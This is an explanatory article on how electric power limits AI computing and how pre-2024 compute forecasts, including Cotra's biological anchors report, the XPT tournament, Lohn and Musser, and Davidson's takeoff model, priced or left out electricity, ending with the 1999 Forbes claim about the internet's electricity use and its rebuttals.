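# Electric power as a limit on AI computing, and its absence from AI forecasts made before 2024

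## Compute, electricity and what a compute forecast does

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots run on specialized chips in data centers, which are buildings full of networked computers powered by electricity. People in the field call the amount of calculation that goes into building or using an AI system its *compute*. For years, researchers have tried to predict when AI will match human abilities, and how quickly it will change the world after that, by projecting how much compute developers will have. Those who published such forecasts before 2024 mostly estimated how much a developer would spend and how much calculation a dollar would buy, and electricity played little or no part in their calculations.

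Since then AI sites have become very large users of power. The leading AI supercomputers hold more than 100,000 chips and draw as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a shortage of grid connections has held back companies rushing to build more AI supercomputers.

### Compute, and why forecasters project it

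The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training one of the most advanced recent models takes around 10²⁶ of them (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Ostrovsky calculates that if everyone on Earth did one step every second, the training would take about 400 million years.

Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of steps per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format then commonly used for training. Eight billion people each doing one step a second would need about a day and a half to do what one H100 does in a second.

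Developers use compute mainly for *training*, in which one very large computation over a large body of data produces a model, and *inference*, in which the finished model answers users. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI's growth. A single chatbot reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP, so that training run equals roughly 400 billion replies, or about 400 for each of the billion or so people who used ChatGPT weekly by June 2026. Developers also spend compute on experiments and on models that they never release. Ostrovsky shows that the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of research compute spending at each of three developers, including OpenAI. The largest training run, which is what forecasters usually project, is therefore one of several uses competing for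 the same power.

People care about what AI can do, but forecasters project compute partly because the two have moved together. Epoch AI attributes a significant portion of recent improvement in AI to growth in computational resources. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, describes a similar belief behind the current building boom, that AI will solve harder problems if given more data and computing power. The industry calls this the scaling laws, though they are only a pattern in past results. Compute is also easier to forecast than intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Compute has a unit, a record going back years and a fairly steady trend that a forecaster can extend, with the compute used in training runs growing about fourfold a year.

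To forecast a *timeline*, a researcher estimates how much compute a human-level system would need and looks for the year in which some developer could afford it. To forecast a *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from significant to transformative, a researcher models how fast extra compute and better software would move AI from one stage to the other. Electricity affects either forecast only through compute. If a power shortage leaves chips idle or unbought, developers have less compute than the forecaster assumed, and the milestone arrives later than forecast. The weaker the link between compute and ability, the less a power shortage matters to these forecasts.

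### Power and energy

Energy is an amount and power is a rate, just as FLOP is an amount and FLOP/s a rate. A watt is one joule of energy per second, and a watt-hour is the energy one watt delivers in an hour. A microwave oven draws a lot of power but uses very little energy in ten seconds. Ostrovsky estimates that this is still more than a free chatbot uses to answer a 100-word message, about 0.6 watt-hours.

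An average American household uses around 29,000 watt-hours of electricity a day, or an average of about 1.2 kilowatts (kW, thousands of watts). A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, enough for about 830 such households. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

The Llama training run shows why the difference between power and energy matters. Its 16,000 chips needed 27 MW of capacity. If the cluster had drawn all of that for the full 72 days, it would have used about 47 gigawatt-hours, as much as 4,400 American households use in a year. If Meta had done the same training in 36 days with twice as many chips, the energy would have stayed the same and the power would have doubled. A developer can buy energy more or less by the unit, but the plant, lines and transformers that deliver the power have to be built before the first chip switches on. Arguments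 about limits on AI are therefore about power, measured in gigawatts.

Power plants and lines must be able to meet the highest demand, so the electricity industry tracks two numbers for each customer: *peak load*, the most the customer draws at once, and *average load*, its average draw over a year. A data center also has a rated capacity, the load it was designed to carry, but usually runs well below it. Dominion, the largest electricity provider in Northern Virginia, has said that the data centers it serves demand 60% of their capacity on average. Experts whom Epoch AI consulted put the share nearer 40–50%. Some of the gap comes from downtime and ordinary fluctuation. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, adds that operators install servers gradually and often ask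 for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. Load also changes quickly in AI data centers, where, according to the IEA, the servers' power draw can repeatedly swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

An H100 has a rated maximum of 700 W, but Epoch AI puts the peak at 1,700 W, more than the average household's draw, once it includes the supporting processors, network, cooling and equipment that distributes electricity around the site. Engineers measure the overhead from cooling and distribution as the ratio of total site power to the power that reaches the computing equipment. This ratio is about 1.2 in AI data centers and up to 1.5 in others. A company with 1 GW of computing equipment therefore needs at least 1.2 GW in total, and a figure in a press release could refer to either quantity. The choice also affects the cost per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the typical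 capital cost of a large AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

### How much power AI draws

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that data centers in the United States used over 20 GW on average, around 4% of the country's average generation of 477 GW in 2023. Most of that power went to non-AI work such as websites and cloud storage. Because data centers use less power on average than their rated capacity, Epoch AI put their total capacity at 33 to 50 GW, with 40 GW as its central guess.

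Epoch AI estimated that AI data centers worldwide had a power capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW). Its researchers counted the chips that the five largest makers had sold since 2022, multiplied each by its rated maximum draw, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover the rest of the facility. The 30 GW figure covers only AI, worldwide, and assumes that every chip runs at full power at once, so it is not directly comparable with the 20 GW figure, which covers every kind of data center in one country.

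The 30 GW figure is also probably too high for the chips operating at the time, since a chip can wait months between sale and use. Epoch AI estimated that cumulative sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents (total computing power, counted in H100s) by the end of 2025 and guessed that 16 million were operating, which would reduce the 30 GW to about 24 GW. Uptime Intelligence, a data-center research group, gave a much lower figure, projecting in 2025 that computing equipment would be drawing 5 GW for generative AI by the end of that year. Much of the gap comes from definitions, because Uptime counted consumption and left out cooling, and its model started from shipments of Nvidia chips. Adding cooling gives about 6.5 GW. Halving the 24 GW, to allow for chips that run below their maximum, gives 12 GW. The remaining difference is a factor of about two, and nobody outside the companies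 can measure their power use directly to settle it.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts the capacity of all data centers worldwide at 120 GW and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The agency also tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites by satellite. Their capacity rose tenfold in 24 months to 17 GW in September 2026, and would reach about 50 GW if the owners finish them all, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The 17 GW is lower than the earlier figure of 30 GW for AI capacity because it leaves out AI chips in ordinary data centers.

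Many published figures are in terawatt-hours, a unit of energy. Dividing an annual figure by the 8,760 hours in a year gives average power, so the IEA's 485 terawatt-hours for the world's data centers in 2025 is about 55 GW. That is 46% of 120 GW of capacity, in line with what Epoch AI's experts said about American sites. The capacity figure is a year newer, so the true share is likely somewhat higher. Energy estimates also differ in what they count. Our World in Data compares the IEA's figure with the Energy Institute's estimate of 788 terawatt-hours for the same year, which includes cryptocurrency mining. S&P Global, which also counts mining, expected North American data centers alone to need 386 terawatt-hours in 2025.

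### Leaving an input out, pricing it, or limiting it

Electricity is one input to compute, alongside chips, money and data. A forecaster can treat each input in one of three ways, and most of the later argument about AI and power is about which one is right.

Suppose a developer has a budget *B* for the year and computing hardware costs *c* per gigawatt. Let *Q* be the amount of hardware, in gigawatts, that the developer can run.

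A forecaster who leaves out electricity calculates the quantity of compute as the budget divided by the cost per unit, *Q = B / c*. This assumes that anyone who can buy the chips can power them. It doesn't necessarily treat power as free. If *c* comes from the hourly price of renting chips, it already includes the owner's electricity bill.

A forecaster who **counts electricity as a cost** adds *e*, the cost of powering each gigawatt of hardware, to *c*, the cost of the hardware itself, and calculates the amount of hardware as *Q = B / (c + e)*. A given budget *B* then buys less hardware, but a larger budget still buys more.

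A forecaster who **limits how much power the developer can get by a given date** adds a ceiling *K(t)*, the most power available to the developer by year *t*, and writes *Q = min( B / (c + e), K(t) )*. Once *Q* reaches the ceiling, more money does not increase it until *K(t)* rises.

Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the infrastructure needed to power a training run's chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips. At that ratio, a budget that would buy 2 GW of chips if chips were the only expense would buy 1.4 GW of chips along with the infrastructure to power them. If the site can get only 1 GW of power that year, it can run only 1 GW of chips. Doubling the budget raises the first two figures to 4 GW and 2.9 GW, but the site can still run only 1 GW.

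The 40% correction cuts compute by a bit under 30%, which developers make up in about three months when training compute grows fourfold a year. If electricity mattered only through its cost, a forecaster who ignored it would have been off by only about that much. Ostrovsky argues similarly that energy is cheap compared with hardware, so operators willing to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power.

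The power supply can grow only as fast as people can build and connect new capacity. The *lead time*, the delay between deciding to add capacity and having it in use, can be longer than the period a forecast covers. Epoch AI thought that, with three to five years' notice, a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get far more power than Epoch's estimates allowed for. If so, treating electricity as a cost could be right for a forecast about 2035 and badly wrong for one about 2027. The size of the error depends on whether developers and utilities started early enough, which can't be inferred from the price of electricity.

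A ceiling also has no effect unless it is the lowest one. Epoch AI's 2024 work is an example of the third treatment. Its researchers estimated the largest training run that power, chip production, data and communication delays would each allow by 2030. Power seemed most likely to be the *binding constraint*, the input whose shortage sets the total, followed by chips. The researchers still judged that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, in line with the existing trend. A forecaster can therefore add a power limit to a model and get the same answer as before.

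This leaves the questions of whether limits on power, from 2024 onward, changed how much computing capacity developers could build, and whether the forecasters went wrong by leaving power out. Answering yes to one does not settle the other. Power shortages could have delayed many sites while total compute still exceeded a forecaster's projection, because developers spent more than expected. A forecaster could also have come close to the right number for 2026 with a model that could not get 2030 right.

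## How forecasts before 2024 calculated future compute

Most researchers who projected AI compute before 2024 used a version of the simplest calculation in the previous section, a budget divided by a cost. They usually turned the cost upside down and expressed it as the number of FLOP that one dollar buys, so the division became a multiplication:

*compute for the largest training run = dollars spent on it × FLOP per dollar*

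The forecaster then has to decide how fast each number on the right will grow, and what will eventually stop it.

### What a developer could afford

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known of these forecasts, a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which Cotra meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She tried to estimate when a developer could afford enough compute to train one such model.

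To estimate how much compute that would take, Cotra made six guesses using the human brain as a reference point, which Epoch AI explains in a summary of the report. The lowest, about 10²⁸ FLOP, was based on the computation one brain performs between birth and the age of 32. The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, counted the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Cotra put 65% of the weight on three guesses in between, which estimated the compute needed to train a neural network with roughly the brain's processing power and had central values from 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP. A 30% or 40% error in the compute available hardly matters compared with a range that wide.

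For the compute available in a given year, Cotra multiplied three numbers:

*C = S × P × A*

Here *S* is what the developer spends on the training run, *P* is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and *A* is algorithmic progress, the number of 2020 FLOP that one FLOP in that year is worth because of better methods.

Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling about a millionfold. She put the largest training run of 2025 at $1 billion and let spending grow until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow 3% a year. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, depending on which of her six hypotheses was right.

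With these inputs, the largest run of 2025 uses $1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2040 the price of compute has halved six times, so a dollar buys 64 times as much. Cotra expected a developer to spend $100 billion on a run by then, which would buy about 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Twenty years of algorithmic progress since 2020, at one halving of the compute needed every three years, multiplies the effective compute by about 100, so the run is equivalent to 2.6 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods. That would be enough for the lowest of the three neural-network guesses, but only about a billionth of what the evolution guess requires. Cotra repeated the calculation for every year and every guess, and estimated a probability of about 8% that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

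Published accounts differ on how fast Cotra expected spending to grow after 2025. Epoch AI gives a doubling time of two years, while Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives 2.5. Rounding probably explains the difference. Cotra projected growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, which is 6.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra called this "about two years". Doubling every two years would give $181 billion in 2040, and doubling every 2.5 years would give $64 billion. The choice between the two doubling times moves the forecast by a year or two.

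Cotra based the $100 billion on what large technology companies could raise, and Hadshar quotes her reasoning from the report. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each held more than $100 billion in cash. Investors valued such companies at about ten times their cash, and Cotra thought that one of them might borrow 10–50% of its market value to train a potentially transformative model, which would add $100–500 billion. She concluded that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring the total to between two and ten times the cost of the final training run, leaving about $100 billion for that run.

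To set her spending cap, she looked at government megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost a total of about 1.7% of one year's US GDP over five years, and the Apollo program cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Her cap of 1% of US GDP was about $230 billion in 2021, so spending that started at $1 billion in 2025 and doubled every two years would reach it in the early 2040s.

Cotra's model has no input for electric power. It limits a developer's spending only by the money available, so a developer with $100 billion in 2040 can spend all of it on one training run, however many gigawatts the chips draw. Electricity is included indirectly, in the price of compute. Cotra based FLOP per dollar on the cost of renting Nvidia's V100, a chip released in 2017, at about $1 an hour. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim points out that a rental price covers all of the owner's costs, including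 energy, plus a markup. Cotra also thought the model was too optimistic about early dates because of bottlenecks that nobody had foreseen. According to Epoch AI's summary, regulation was one example.

Cotra's forecast for 2030 was well below the power limit estimated later, even though she set no power limit. Extending the same inputs to 2030 gives between 6 × 10²⁷ and 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, depending on the doubling time. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the largest training run likely to be possible by 2030, which took power into account, was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, at least 20 times more.

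### Electricity inside the price of compute

Cotra did mention power in her appendix on hardware prices, where she described how FLOP per dollar might rise about 144-fold in 20 years. Heim summarizes this gain as the product of five factors. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3. Designing chips specifically for deep learning contributes a factor of 6, which Cotra split into 3 from spending less of the chip's cost on moving data and 2 from calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

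The other three factors are each 2 and come from chips getting cheaper as the technology matures. If chips improve more slowly from one generation to the next, chip makers can spread their research costs over more sales, and buyers can spread the purchase price over more years of use. The last factor of 2 comes from mass production, specialization and more intense optimization, which would lower the cost of owning a chip relative to the cost of the power it consumes. The product, 3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2, is 144, or one doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the 2.5 years she used in the model.

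Cotra weighed chips against electricity as two parts of the price of compute. In the notation of the previous section, the last factor lowers *c*, the cost of the hardware, but not *e*, the cost of powering it. Once the hardware is cheap enough, most of the remaining cost is electricity, and compute gets cheaper only if chips do more FLOP per joule or electricity gets cheaper. This small part of the model uses the second treatment of power, electricity as a cost, while the rest uses the first.

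Cotra had little confidence in these figures. She called the hardware forecasts the part of her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken" and said that she had not interviewed any hardware experts. According to Hadshar, she found three errors within two years. Nvidia's next chip, the A100, did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100. Large companies paid a half to a third of the public rental price. Developers were getting about half of a chip's maximum speed, while she had assumed a third. Together these corrections multiply FLOP per dollar by 6 to 13, and in 2022 Cotra raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. With the new figure, her projection for 2030 comes to 6 × 10²⁸ to 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, much closer to Epoch AI's power-limited estimate.

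Many published figures for FLOP/s per dollar divide a chip's speed by its purchase price. A later part of *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that such figures commonly ignore the cost of running the chip, including electricity. Two forecasters who use the same number of FLOP per dollar may therefore have made different assumptions about electricity costs.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) avoids this confusion by calculating the cost of a training run as the sum of a hardware cost and a separate energy cost. The hardware cost is the price of the chips multiplied by the fraction of their working life that the run uses. If a run takes a tenth of the time before the owner replaces the chips, its hardware cost is a tenth of their price.

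The energy term can be small, as the same method shows for Meta's Llama run, which needed 27 MW for 72 days. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, a site of that size costs about $0.8 billion. If the owner writes it off over three years, the 72 days account for about $53 million. The 47 gigawatt-hours of electricity cost about $4 million at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Including electricity raises the cost of the run by about 7%, less than any one of the three corrections that Cotra made in 2022.

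### The same model with other people's numbers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. Some questions were close to the inputs of Cotra's model, so Hadshar and the institute could put the answers into it. About 31 superforecasters answered each of these questions, and their median answers differed a lot from Cotra's.

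| Input | Cotra (2020) | XPT superforecasters, median (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Years for that cost to double | 2 to 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Probability that the compute is affordable by 2050 | about 46% | about 20% |

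Replacing Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' moves the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. Spending growth accounts for more of that shift than any other input. Cotra worked backwards from what companies could afford, while many of the superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to what training runs cost at the time. One team put that cost at around $10 million, with little change for several years.

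A training cost of $35 million that doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $300 million by 2050. At the superforecasters' price of compute, that would buy roughly 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2050, less than a tenth of what Epoch AI later thought possible by 2030 under a power limit. The superforecasters' spending forecast was too low by 2023, when Epoch AI's estimate of the most expensive run to date was already above their median for the end of 2024. That estimate was still less than a tenth of the $1 billion Cotra forecast for 2025.

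The tournament's question about FLOP per dollar used the retail price of a processor at its release, so the answers should exclude electricity. Some participants considered it anyway. In comments that Hadshar quotes, one team listed electricity, data-center use and researchers' salaries as bigger costs than the hardware. It also expected energy costs to fall again after the pandemic. Another participant reasoned that experiments longer than a few months seemed unwise, so the amount a developer could spend on one run might depend on how much work it could do in parallel, or on the size of its data center. This idea didn't lead to a number in the forecast, but it came closer to a physical limit, because a run with a deadline can only grow by using more chips, and so more power, at once.

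### Extending a trend until it breaks

Cotra and the superforecasters projected spending forward from a starting point. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) instead took an existing trend in compute and asked how long anyone could pay for it. They are researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University.

Lohn and Musser took their trend from researchers at OpenAI, who reported in 2018 that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and it cost about $450 at Google's rental prices for its own AI chips. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, which would cost roughly $1.65 million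 at those prices.

On this trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would take just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. Keeping the price of compute constant, Lohn and Musser calculated that in October 2022 the largest run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory that cost $3.5 billion. In May 2023 it would reach the $13 billion that physicists spent on finding the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would pass the GDP of the United States. US GDP is more than 50,000 times $450 million, so reaching it takes about 16 doublings, or about four and a half years at 3.4 months each.

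Cheaper compute would only slightly delay the point at which the run costs more than US GDP. That point would come in November 2026 if FLOP per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The delay is small because the trend multiplies compute by more than 130 over two years, while even the faster improvement in price only halves the cost of each FLOP.

Lohn and Musser then dropped the assumption that a developer could always find enough chips to buy. From Nvidia's sales, they estimated that about 35 million AI chips (accelerators) reached data centers each year, and they assumed that each lasted three years and did 1.63 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Three years' supply, running for three years, would do about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. On the trend, one model would need that much compute by the end of 2025, which would take every accelerator in every data center for three years.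 Lohn and Musser thought 35 million was probably too high, because data-center chips cost more than consumer ones and so make up a smaller share of units than of revenue. But even ten times as many chips would delay the date by only one year, to December 2026.

Their third limit was coordination. The largest models no longer fit on one processor, so engineers divide each copy among many and pass intermediate results between them. The 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model, which Nvidia and Microsoft announced in October 2021, needed 280 processors for a single copy. As the number grows, processors spend more time waiting for data. Lohn and Musser called this arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would occupy 83,000 chips for a year and cost over $2 billion. They thought a government could afford this, and it would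 use only about 0.2% of a year's supply of chips. The hard part would be getting the chips to work together, though the leading AI supercomputers now hold more than 83,000.

Power supply isn't one of the three limits. Lohn and Musser chose cloud prices because they include cooling, building space and other operating needs, so, like Cotra, they treat electricity as part of the rental price. They discuss energy use in an endnote, as an environmental matter. They went further than Cotra on chips, setting a ceiling that more spending couldn't raise. This is the third treatment described in the previous section, applied to chips instead of power.

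Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last. They suspected that it had already slowed, since GPT-3 was well below it, and Epoch AI later found evidence that it was breaking when OpenAI published it. They didn't project a slower trend that developers could afford. If compute had instead grown fourfold a year from GPT-3 in mid-2020, the largest run at the end of 2025 would have taken about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Lohn and Musser's price of $450 per petaFLOPS-day, it would have cost about $3.4 billion, which a large technology company can pay. Lohn and Musser showed that elevenfold growth had to end, but they gave no reason for growth to fall below fourfold by 2026.

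### Chips as the ceiling

A takeoff forecast needs to cover physical supply in more detail than a timeline forecast does. Once AI is valuable enough to attract almost unlimited money, the budget no longer indicates how much compute will be available, and the forecaster needs to know what else will run short. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) addresses this question directly.

Davidson mostly measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. A task is readily automatable if AI could do it after less than a year of engineering and reorganization, and if there is enough compute to run the copies needed to replace all the workers. The measure therefore depends on compute for both training and running AI.

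At some point in Davidson's model the key actors "wake up" to how much AI could be worth, and investment rises quickly. From then on, global compute depends on how fast engineers can design better chips and how fast factories can make more of them. Davidson puts growth in the number of chips at about 22% a year, which would double it every three and a half years. He bases this rate on the revenue growth of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the advanced chips, on how fast countries raised munitions output in wartime, and on how long it takes to build a chip factory, or fab. TSMC's revenue reflects the industry's growth in ordinary conditions, while munitions output suggests how fast production can grow when a government treats it as urgent. Construction times matter because a company that orders a fab today can't sell chips from it for years, however much it is willing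 to pay.

The largest training run can grow faster than 22% a year for a while, because one developer can take a growing share of the world's chips:

*compute for the largest run = chips in the world × share used × FLOP per chip during the run*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips rises from 1% to 10% over four years. The number of chips grows 2.2-fold in that time, so the run's compute grows 22-fold even if the chips don't improve. Once the share reaches 100%, the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's chips multiply and improve. The rising share also concentrates power demand, because a run that uses ten times the share of the chips needs ten times the share of the power, even if total AI power demand grows slowly.

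Davidson treats chip supply as the main limit on how many AI systems people could run. He assumes that the human brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that an A100, which delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, rents for $1 an hour, so renting enough A100s to match the brain would cost about $10 an hour. He expects the price to keep falling but warns that heavy demand could push it back up, in which case chip supply would be "the key bottleneck of how many AIs we run". The $1 is Google's rental price, so it includes the cost of electricity, as in Cotra's model.

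One of Davidson's milestones is the year in which the world could run ten billion AI systems that can do virtually any cognitive task. If each one needed as much compute as his figure for the brain, together they would need 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or ten billion H100s running at full speed. Epoch AI counted chip sales equivalent to about 20 million H100s through the end of 2025, or one five-hundredth of that number. At 22% growth a year, the number of chips would take more than 30 years to grow 500-fold. In a takeoff that lasts a few years, most of the growth would therefore have to come from better chips and from software that does the same work with less compute. Software progress needs no extra electricity, and the power that better chips need depends on how much of the improvement is in FLOP per joule.

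Davidson's model also limits how far AI can raise economic output, because thinking can't replace physical capital, such as what is needed to build a house. If capital and technology stayed fixed, unlimited AI labor would raise GDP only about fourfold. He warns that his forecasts of economic impact leave out several possible delays and that his framework is more reliable for forecasting AI capabilities.

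In Davidson's calculation, chips limit compute, and the lead time he counts is the time it takes to build a fab. A forecaster would need the same structure to account for power, with power stations in place of fabs.

In March 2024, just after the other forecasts, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a projection that also checked future compute against cost and hardware limits. According to CNAS, by the late 2020s or early 2030s the most advanced models could be trained with about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and this growth seemed possible "within anticipated cost and hardware constraints". At fourfold growth a year, compute would reach that level in five years, or by 2028, so the later part of the range allows for some slowing.

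CNAS also estimated that better algorithms would raise effective compute to about a million times GPT-4's, with algorithms and chips each contributing a factor of 1,000. A power shortage could delay only the growth from chips, because developers could still use the better algorithms on whatever chips they could run.

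## What was said about AI and electricity before 2024

Most people who wrote about AI and electricity before 2024 treated electricity as a running cost or a source of emissions, and hardly anyone asked how many gigawatts a developer could get by a given year. There were decent reasons not to ask. Electricity was a small part of the cost of training, and even the largest runs drew little power compared with a national grid. US demand had barely grown for years, and an earlier prediction that computers would overwhelm the grid had turned out badly wrong.

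### A small share of the bill

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated what developers had spent on training the leading models released up to the end of 2023. They calculated the electricity bill from the servers' rated power, the fraction of it that the chips draw in practice (about 75% for Nvidia's and 43% for Google's), the overhead for cooling and distribution, the length of the training run and the average industrial price of electricity. Electricity averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy, compared with 44% for the AI chips, 29% for the rest of the servers and 17% for the network. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, they also counted staff and earlier experiments, which reduced electricity's share to between 2% and 6%.

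If electricity is 9% of a run's cost, doubling the electricity price makes the run 9% more expensive, and even a tenfold rise would add only about 80%.

Heim had reached a similar answer in 2021 with a much rougher calculation. In a footnote to *Transformative AI and Compute*, he put the power draw of an Nvidia A100 at 6.5 kW, which at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $6,800 a year, against a purchase price of $200,000 to $300,000. Those figures fit a server with eight A100s better than a single chip, but only their ratio matters here. Over three years the electricity costs about $20,500, or 6–9% of the combined cost of hardware and electricity.

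Heim therefore counted energy as an operating cost and thought it fair to neglect for the time being. He wanted researchers to keep watching it, since electricity's share of the cost would grow if chips got cheaper. His list of open research questions included whether shortages in chip manufacturing could slow AI down, but its question about energy was about how the purchase price of hardware compares with the cost of running it.

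All of these figures concern the price of electricity, and a low price doesn't shorten the lead time for a grid connection.

### A few dozen megawatts

The amounts of power involved were also small. Cottier and colleagues estimated that Google needed around 35 MW to train Gemini Ultra, which it announced in December 2023. That was the most power used by any training run in their data, and it is less than 0.01% of average US generation.

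Earlier training runs needed less power. The power required for the leading runs had grown about 2.2-fold a year, which implies roughly 2 MW for GPT-3 in mid-2020, though any single run can be far from the trend. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy. If OpenAI used A100 servers at Heim's prices and spent about a fifth of the money on networking, it would have bought between 2,200 and 3,300 servers. With cooling, the servers would draw something like 17 to 25 MW.

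A forecaster in 2021 or 2022 who looked up the largest known training run would have found a load comparable to that of a big factory, which a utility can usually supply without difficulty. The problem was the growth rate, because a load that grows 2.2-fold a year becomes about 50 times larger in five years.

### An input that money can buy

Some people who followed chip progress discussed energy and concluded that it would not stop developers from scaling up. In online discussions in the early 2020s, one participant argued that energy might become the dominant cost of computing in the long run, but that developers could increase their supply almost without limit if they were willing to pay. He argued that a supercomputer made of 100,000 wafer-scale processors (single chips about the size of a dinner plate) would need only about as much power as the largest existing solar farms could produce,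 and that a project that big could also build its own power plant.

Critics also worried mostly about price. They pointed out that chips used no more than about a thousand times the minimum energy physically required for ordinary computing, so efficiency gains would eventually run out, which would limit how far the price of compute could fall.

Economists would call the first view a belief in a flat long-run supply curve, meaning that given time, people can produce more of something at about the same cost per unit. The energy analyst Amory Lovins said this about electricity in 1984, calling its long-run supply curve "as flat as the Kansas horizon". Even if that is true, lead times limit what a developer can get within a year or two. Another weakness of the solar comparison is that a solar farm's rating is its output in full sun. Over a year it averages perhaps a quarter of that, and a training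 run needs power all night.

### The false alarm of 1999

Anyone who predicted before 2024 that computers would strain the grid had to contend with a famous mistaken forecast. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in a *Forbes* article, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, that all computing used 13%, and that half of the grid would be powering the digital economy within ten years.

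Huber and Mills estimated that a typical PC with its peripherals drew 1,000 W. At that rate, twelve hours online a week uses 624 kilowatt-hours a year, which they rounded up to about 1,000. They then added servers, routers and other network equipment, for a total of 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or an average of 33 GW. That is well above the 20 GW that Epoch AI estimated for all American data centers in 2024, but Huber and Mills also counted home and office computers.

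Lovins emailed Mills to ask for his sources, and their argument appears in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins about the electricity used by the Internet* (1999). Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote to *Forbes* that a PC and monitor used about 150 W, and that the article's figure for the number of PCs in businesses was twice the true one. Lovins pointed out that the Greening Earth Society, which he described as a propaganda arm of a coal industry group, had sponsored Mills's underlying report.

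Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, gave the most thorough reply. He and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley had redone Mills's calculation with measured data, which cut the estimate of the internet's share of electricity use by a factor of about eight. They put all office, telecommunications and network equipment, including the electricity used to manufacture it, at about 3% of US consumption, where Mills had claimed 13%. As a check that didn't require an inventory of equipment, Koomey also noted that growth in electricity sales had slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year when the internet took off.

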